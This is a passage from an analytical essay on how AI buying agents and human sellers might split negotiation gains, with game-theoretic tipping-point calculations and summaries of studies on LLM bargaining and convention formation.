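The hours a human seller has already spent on a negotiation are gone whether it succeeds or fails. Like background income, they change every payoff equally, so they do not move the tipping point. The cost of starting again does move it, and so does having another buyer. Five more hours at an assumed $40 an hour would cost $200, which is only half a unit. A private seller with no other buyer would then have a no-deal payoff of about −0.5. A dealer with a second buyer waiting would have one of about 3.5,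 because selling to that buyer will bring in at least 4 units before the half-unit cost. With demands of 4 and 6, the tipping point is 0.69 for the private seller and 0.20 for the dealer.

As before, comparing extremely fast agents with extremely slow ones shows how much they gain or lose from speed:

| Agents with demands of 4 and 6 | Win if extremely fast | Would win if extremely slow |
|---|---|---|
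| Two other sellers, facing private sellers | 53% | 69% |
| Five other sellers, facing private sellers | 79% | 69% |
| Two other sellers, facing busy dealers | 53% | 20% |
| Five other sellers, facing busy dealers | 79% | 20% |

In the first row, the agents win more than half the time but would do better if they adapted slowly. Speed is a large advantage against busy dealers. Speed therefore does not help most against a seller with little to fall back on.

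We don't know which row describes real markets, partly because CarEdge measures the time its customers save and not the time sellers lose. It estimates that its customers saved 724,116 hours, or about 4.6 per negotiation. Dealers sent about ten messages per negotiation, but some may have been automatic replies. Canadian Auto Dealer cites research that car buyers will pay roughly $1,100 extra to avoid haggling, which is nearly three units in the Camry example. That gives buyers a reason to use agents, but we can infer little from it about salespeople, whose job is to haggle.

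### Whether agents use their alternatives

An agent with other sellers available can still behave as if it had none. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which AI agents acted for both customers and businesses. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses they found. They also chose the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time, and almost never chose the third.

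Total customer benefit in one of the restaurant markets fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Sonnet 4 when the search returned 100 businesses instead of three. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents with more options talk to more unsuitable businesses, then accept an early offer from one of them. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may compare offers better.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) found a similar problem in simulated markets for expert services. Customer agents kept approaching experts even when they would have earned more on average by staying out of the market, and expert agents often accepted losses when they could have earned zero. An agent that ignores its alternatives like this has the tipping point in the top row of the fallback table, no matter how many sellers it could have approached.

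An agent's instructions can change its behaviour without changing its owner's real costs. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between language models acting as buyers and suppliers. They distinguish the owner's actual cost of delay from the patience the owner writes into the agent's prompt. The stated patience accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that their design could explain. By the same reasoning, an owner could tell an agent that it has a good alternative when it has none. The agent would demand more, and the owner would lose any deals that failed as a result.

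So an agent's fallback is likely to be good in principle, but we don't know how much it affects the agent's demands. The lab experiment by Fu and colleagues with human participants doesn't settle this, because neither the person nor the AI had a second partner to turn to, and both received nothing if the last offer failed.

### How unequal the split is likely to be

Moderately unequal splits seem more likely than extreme ones. In the Camry experiment, the most common results were an even split and no deal. Outcomes varied at least as much when agents bargained as when people bargained for themselves, although every owner had the same goal. Imas and colleagues trace much of the variation to the instructions owners gave their agents.

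Liang and Xu found that the average split depended on which company made the models. When models from the same company bargained with each other, the buyer got an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's, or 4, 5 and 7 units in the 10-unit division. With one of Alibaba's models, the buyer got 91%, so very unequal splits are possible, but most of the averages were much closer to even.

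Prices can make a split look more equal than it is. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes research in which retail buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more. On a $20,000 car, that would be $400, or one of the 10 units. In Anthropic's marketplace, items sold for $24.18 on average when a stronger Claude model sold to a weaker one, and for $18.63 when both sides used the stronger model. These gaps come from differences in negotiating ability and are not evidence that either side adapted faster.

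Data on real car sales can't show how the buyer and dealer split the gains. CarEdge defines savings as the highest quote minus the final one, and calculates them only where it has several quotes for the same car, which is about 35,000 of its 157,314 negotiations. A fifth of those saved nothing, a third saved between $1,000 and $3,000, and 9% saved over $5,000. Without knowing the lowest price each dealer would have accepted, we can't tell whether a $2,000 saving left the dealer with the larger or the smaller share. CarEdge also reports that negotiations with four or more rounds saved $3,149 on average, compared with $1,302 for those with two. Persistence may explain the difference, but so may inflated first quotes, which leave more to haggle over.

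Since even splits are common, the calculation should include a demand of 5. Suppose the sellers have no fallback, every mix of their three opening demands is equally likely, and the agents' fallbacks are calculated as before. The agents then end up with these average shares of the 10 units:

| Agents | Demands of 4, 5 and 6 | Demands of 3, 5 and 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely fast, no other seller | 4.5 | 4.8 |
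| Extremely fast, one other seller | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| Extremely fast, two other sellers | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Extremely fast, five other sellers | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| Extremely slow | 5.5 | 5.2 |

With demands of 4, 5 and 6, the agents do slightly better adapting slowly than quickly, even when they have five other sellers to turn to. Based on the two-demand calculation, speed should help them in a similar case, but allowing an even split removes that advantage. With demands of 3, 5 and 7, speed helps once they have two other sellers. With 2, 5 and 8, it helps even when they have no other sellers, and fast agents average 5.6 units compared with 4.4 for slow ones.

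Speed itself is therefore unlikely to earn agents more (a Red Queen effect in the strict sense) when splits are nearly even and sellers have no fallback. It becomes likely to do so when splits are more unequal and agents compare several offers, or when sellers have good alternatives too. For example, if sellers have a fallback of 3.5 and the demands are 4, 5 and 6, slow agents average 4.7 units, while fast agents with five other sellers get 5.3.

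Field trials could replace some of these assumptions with measurements. *AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Deng, 2026) is a trial on the Chinese second-hand marketplace Xianyu, registered in February 2026, with no results yet in its registry entry. The plan is for 100 buyers to contact 2,000 real sellers, some without AI, some with AI that supplies information, and some with AI that also drafts their messages. Because the type of help is assigned at random, the trial can show how it affects discounts. To see a convention form, researchers would also have to track prices in the same population of sellers over months of dealing with agents.

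Sellers may soon use agents too. CarEdge expects dealers to respond to buying agents with their own, since paying a salesperson and a manager to negotiate with software makes little sense. If both sides then adapted at the same speed, any remaining advantage would have to come from their payoffs, alternatives or initial demands.

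## Applying the checks to AI agents and people: learning, population size and first demands

When buying agents and sellers face equally large payoff differences, the buying agents count as the faster side if their mix of demands changes more than the sellers' over the same few weeks. An agent that closes a thousand deals a day but never changes its demands is not fast in this sense.

### Which kind of speed agents have

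If AI agents revise their demands every week and sellers revise theirs every few months, the agents most resemble a population with shorter generations, one of the four sources of speed in Veller and colleagues' model. This kind of speed affects who gains in the short run but not in the long run, as long as mistakes and experiments are rare.

Some language models also react very reliably to success and failure, which resembles stronger selection. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) paired agents at random and rewarded each pair for choosing the same name from a list. Agents running on Llama 3.1 repeated a name that had just worked 99.4% of the time and dropped one that had just failed 97.3% of the time. People can be much less responsive. In the experiment by Mohseni and colleagues, some participants kept making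 a choice that cost them money.

Stronger selection and shorter generations have the same effect in the short run, but the effect of stronger selection reverses in the long run. Which kind of speed the agents have therefore matters only if the process runs long enough for that reversal to happen.

### Many agents, few models

Thousands of buying agents may run on a handful of language models, and agents that share a model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the choices of any two agents have a correlation of ρ. The share of N agents that demands High then fluctuates as much as it would among

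N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

independent agents. With a correlation of 0.1, 10,000 agents fluctuate like 10 independent ones.

This makes it far easier for a convention to break down. Suppose 100 agents have settled on accepting 4 while the sellers demand 6. The sellers do better by demanding 4 once more than a third of the agents demand 6. Suppose each independent decision-maker has a 10% chance of switching to 6 in each period, and that a period is long enough for sellers to notice and respond.

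| How the 100 agents decide | Chance that more than a third demand 6 |
|---|---|
| Each agent separately | about 1 in 14 billion |
| Ten models with ten agents each | about 1 in 78 |
| Two models with 50 agents each | about 1 in 5 |

The average agent deviates equally often in all three rows. Only the correlation differs.

Correlated mistakes can also make the agents lose a convention they prefer. With demands of 4 and 6, this happens only if more than two thirds of them ask for 4 by mistake, and the chance of that is about 1 in 110,000 when they share ten models. Sharing models therefore helps the agents more than it hurts them at these demands. With demands of 3 and 7, it hurts them more than it helps, because agents sharing ten models have about a 1 in 6,800 chance of leaving the worse convention and about a 1 in 610 chance of losing the better one.

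Adding more copies of a model removes some kinds of chance but not others. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) simulated the name-matching game with populations of two to about 10,000 agents, using choice probabilities taken from four models. In small populations, early luck often decided which of two words won. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement settled on the same word. That size was two agents for one combination of model and words and about 10,000 for another.

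The winning word also depended on the model. Choosing between "her" and "his", groups of 24 agents tended towards "her" with two models and "his" with the other two, although single agents showed almost the same initial preferences in all four. A large population averages out differences in individual agents' experiences but keeps any bias they share. It is therefore a poor assumption that starting mixes are evenly spread when all the agents run on one model.

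Both members of a pair wanted to match, so these agents had no conflict of interest. Every population also consisted of copies of a single model. Neither condition holds in a market with several competing agents and human sellers.

Conventions among agents can be very stable. In experiments by Flint Ashery and colleagues, populations that had agreed on a name usually kept it indefinitely. The researchers then added agents that always used a different name. The share needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the name the population had started with. Populations abandoned one of the weaker names even without any such agents.

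The short-run results are the ones to use for agents and sellers. Veller and colleagues' estimate for small populations starts at 1,000 generations, which would take 19 years if everyone reconsidered once a week. Shared models could shorten this considerably, but the models, the instructions and the sellers' alternatives would all change in the meantime. A new model on a large platform is better treated as a new starting mix than as another random error.

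Population size depends on how many models and sets of instructions the agents use and how much of the market each one covers, so the number of agents is a poor guide to it.

### What makes an agent change its demands

An agent could learn by best-responding to demands it remembers, or its owner could copy instructions that have worked for others. The agent could also keep its habits from training until a new version replaces it.

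The clearest evidence for best responses comes from another name-matching game. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) ran 432 simulations with 16 agents, each linked to three others and remembering its last 2, 5 or 10 encounters. They tested how well two rules fitted the agents' choices. Under one, an agent chooses the best reply to what its partners have recently done. Under the other, it repeats whatever has earned it the most. The best-reply rule fitted better at every memory length. The agents ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, but two other companies' models made the same choice in about 95% of 240 sampled situations.

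However, a name-matching game cannot show how agents would bargain. The best reply to a partner's name is the same name, so best-responding and copying look identical. In the 10-unit division, the best reply to a demand of 6 is 4, while copying it makes the deal fail.

In the simulations, whether a short memory made agents fast also depended on the network. In well-mixed networks, agents took 419 rounds to settle down when they remembered two encounters and 615 when they remembered ten. In networks made up of tight clusters, they took 926 rounds with the shorter memory and 190 with the longer one, because agents with long memories quickly settled on different names in different clusters.

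*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect best responses. It proves that agents that update their beliefs in a suitable way eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium in a repeated game, so neither side could gain much by changing its strategy alone. But both bargaining conventions are Nash equilibria, so the theorem does not predict which one the agents would reach.

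Other experiments suggest that many models follow fixed habits even when the payoffs change. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve models in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other accepts or refuses. The models received offers of 10 to 50 points. Refusing earned them nothing in one version and 40 points in the other, where they should therefore have refused any lower offer.

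Only one model set its threshold at 40 in the second version, and it was the only one trained specifically to reason. Two others moved their threshold part of the way, and two moved it in the wrong direction. One accepted every offer in both versions, even taking 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40. Such an agent would also ignore a good fallback in a car negotiation. These were fairly small models playing single games, so the results are little evidence about learning from experience, and the leading models of late 2026 may respond to payoffs much better.

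Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* that whether GPT-5 learned from success depended on its partner. Partners took turns describing abstract figures for each other to identify. Over 50 rounds, accuracy rose from 56% to 99% for two copies of the model, from 81% to 93% for two people, and from 54% to only about 70% for mixed pairs. When the model described a figure to a person, it was no more likely to reuse its wording after a success than after a failure. Success made reuse more likely in every other pairing that involved the model, and prompting it to write more like a person restored the effect with human partners.

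Owners can learn even when their agents do not. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues ran a negotiation competition (*Advancing AI Negotiations*, 2025) in which 253 entrants wrote instructions for agents. Entrants saw the results of a practice round and then had five days to experiment before submitting a final version. The agents could negotiate at any hour, but their strategies changed only when people rewrote the instructions.

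The learning rule depends on how an operator sets up its agents. Agents that keep a record of recent deals may approximate memory-based best response, while those that start each negotiation with no memory keep the same disposition until someone changes their instructions or model.

### How the fast side can turn out to be the slow one

Suppose AI buying agents keep the same model and instructions for six months, while sellers adjust their demands every month. The agents' adaptation rate is then zero, however many deals they make. The sellers are the fast side, and they respond to whatever the agents demanded at the start.

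The rule for extreme speed then applies with the roles exchanged. With demands of 4 and 6 and no fallbacks, the sellers' tipping point is 0.67, meaning that sellers do better by demanding 6 when more than 67% of the agents accept 4. If 80% accept 4, a seller earns an average of 4.8 by demanding 6 and 4 by demanding 4, so sellers learn to insist on 6. The next version of the agents then faces sellers who nearly all demand 6, and its best reply is 4. If only half the agents accept 4, a seller who demands 6 earns an average of 3, so sellers learn to accept 4 and the next version can demand 6.

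A fixed disposition is therefore valuable only if it is demanding enough. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in a model of the ultimatum game. The model had 100 human proposers and 100 human responders, who copied successful members of their own group, and AI agents that never changed. When people copied success very reliably, about 58 AI responders that refused anything below half were enough to make nearly everyone offer and expect half. Adding only AI proposers that always offered half had no effect, because people who offered less still earned more. People could also copy the AI agents, so the effect did not come only from refused offers.

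Some experimental evidence suggests that language models can be the less flexible side. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, put people and agents in groups of 24 and had them describe the same abstract shape over 40 rounds. After each round, participants saw a randomly chosen partner's description and a score for how similar the two descriptions were. When an eighth of the group were agents, the agents seemed to move further towards the people's descriptions than the people did towards theirs, but with only three agents the difference could easily be due to chance. When a third or more were agents, people moved significantly further towards the agents.

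The agents began with more similar descriptions than the people did, and changed them less. Both differences gave the agents influence, so the result can't be attributed to speed alone. A weaker model that could not keep its descriptions consistent had less influence. But the agents and people belonged to a single group with a shared goal, whereas buyers and sellers form two groups that want different conventions.

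### What people demand of AI

Sellers may also make tougher demands when they know they are dealing with an agent. In the group-bargaining experiment by Godazgar and colleagues, some players labelled human faced one opponent labelled human and one labelled AI. In their first proposal in a round, these players offered the opponent labelled human an average of 3.3 of the 12 points and the one labelled AI 2.4. The gap did not clearly change over ten rounds with the same partners.

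People who appeared as AI did not know how others saw them and had no reason to behave differently, so the difference came from how others treated them. The difference was smaller in final agreements between two players, where people did not keep reliably more when their partner was labelled AI. People may also react differently to real agents once they have seen how those agents bargain.

People's expectations of AI may help explain such openings. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) studied a paid game in which players choose numbers and try to get closest to a set fraction of the average. If everyone reasons perfectly and expects others to do so, they all choose zero. More people chose zero against language models than against other people, and those who did said they expected the models to reason well and to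 cooperate. A seller who expects an agent to cooperate has a reason to try demanding High, but the study did not test bargaining, so it does not show that sellers would do this.

### How language models open and concede

Language models differ in how they bargain. In Bin Tareaf's tests, their average offers in the ultimatum game ranged from 20% to 60% of the total, while people offer about 40% on average. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), most of the models accepted smaller offers than people did, and GPT accepted as little as $1 in all 100 simulations.

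Language models were again more accommodating in the trading game in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). Groups of three traded chips that each player valued differently. The researchers had 216 people play, then replayed their games with language models in their place. GPT-4o proposed trades that gave other players a good deal, and they usually accepted. People proposed trades that looked fairer but were refused more often. In the version with three kinds of chip, both achieved about 60% of the possible gains. But people and models never played each other, so the study cannot show which would have given way.

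A negotiation over a single price produced much tougher openings. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), the lowest price the seller could accept was $225,000, and the midpoint of the possible prices was $230,000. People opened close to the midpoint and settled there. Every model acting as a buyer opened at $225,000, which amounts to demanding all 10 units. This is the most ambitious offer a seller could still accept, though the paper treats it as a failure to assert value. GPT-4.1-nano still made concessions after opening there, and its deals averaged $228,500, or 6.5 units for the buyer.

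Instructions can make AI agents more accommodating or more demanding. The competition held by Vaccaro and colleagues produced about 120,000 negotiations between agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini. Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals but got less from each one, while agents with more dominant instructions got more when they reached a deal. This is the trade-off between accommodating and demanding, but the agents had no memory of earlier negotiations, so no convention could form. In a separate part of the competition, 259 people completed 1,550 negotiations with the agents. The researchers were still collecting data because they needed about 100 negotiations per agent for a reliable ranking.

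### Two markets with different first demands

Suppose the agents adapt much faster than the sellers, and the demands are 4 and 6. An agent with no fallback has a tipping point of 0.67, and one with a fallback of 3 has a tipping point of 0.33. In one market, 80% of sellers start by accepting 4 and the rest demand 6, while in another only 20% start by accepting 4. The table adds an evenly divided market for comparison. An agent that demands 4 always earns 4.

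| Sellers who open with 4 | Agent's average from demanding 6, p* = 0.67 | Agent's average from demanding 6, p* = 0.33 | Where very fast agents end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.8 | 5.4 | 6 with either tipping point |
| 50% | 3.0 | 4.5 | 4 at p* = 0.67, 6 at p* = 0.33 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 3.6 | 4 with either tipping point |

The difference between the two tipping points matters only if between a third and two thirds of sellers accommodate at the start.

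To see how much speed contributes, suppose the agents were the slow side instead, and sellers with no fallback responded to them. If 80% of each side opens with 4, fast agents end up with 6 and slow agents with 4. If only 20% of each side opens with 4, fast agents end up with 4 and slow agents with 6. Speed gains the agents two units when both sides start out generous, loses them two when both start out tough, and makes no difference when one starts out generous and the other tough.

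A dislike of bargaining with AI could change the outcome even if it affected few sellers. Suppose 70% of sellers would accept 4 from a human buyer, but only 60% would accept it from an agent. If the tipping point were 0.67, this drop would leave very fast agents with 4 instead of 6. If it were 0.33, the drop would make no difference.

Many sellers may prefer to ask for half. If demands of 5 are also possible and very few sellers ask for 4, a fast agent does best by demanding 5 as long as fewer than 20% of sellers insist on 6. Above 20%, it does best by demanding 4. If the possible demands are 3, 5 and 7 instead, the threshold is 40%. A strong custom of equal division would therefore remove most of the effect of speed, but a fairly small group of sellers who insist on more than half could break the custom when the unequal split is close to equal.

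Opening demands are the least certain of these conditions and probably the most important. The experiments give some reason to expect human sellers to bargain harder when they know they face AI, which would hurt fast agents. But the experiments do not show what share of real sellers would insist on High. Agents' own opening demands vary so much between models and instructions that an operator would have to measure them.

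### The missing test of learning speed

None of these studies gave people and agents different learning speeds in a game where the two groups wanted different conventions. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert varied memory between simulations, but every agent within a simulation had the same amount.

Chen and colleagues made the closest attempt by varying how willing agents were to change. In groups where a third of the members were agents, they told some agents to hold on to their own descriptions and others to adopt more from their partners. They divided the agents' contribution to the group's final concepts by the agents' contribution to its final vocabulary. This ratio was 0.60 without special instructions, 1.30 with persistent agents and 0.34 with adaptable ones. Persistence seems to have given agents more influence over concepts, but the ratio can also rise because agents contribute less to the vocabulary.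 Persistence also weakened agreement within the group. Nobody in this game gained at anyone else's expense, so the result does not show that slow agents would earn more in a bargain.

A direct test could have people repeatedly bargain with agents that open with the low demand half the time. Some agents would keep that mix throughout, while others would respond to the last few demands they had faced. The tipping-point test predicts that the adaptive agents will end up with less than the fixed ones when the demands are 4 and 6, but with more when they are 2 and 8. The participants should not know which kind of agent they face, or they could deliberately hold out against the ones that learn.
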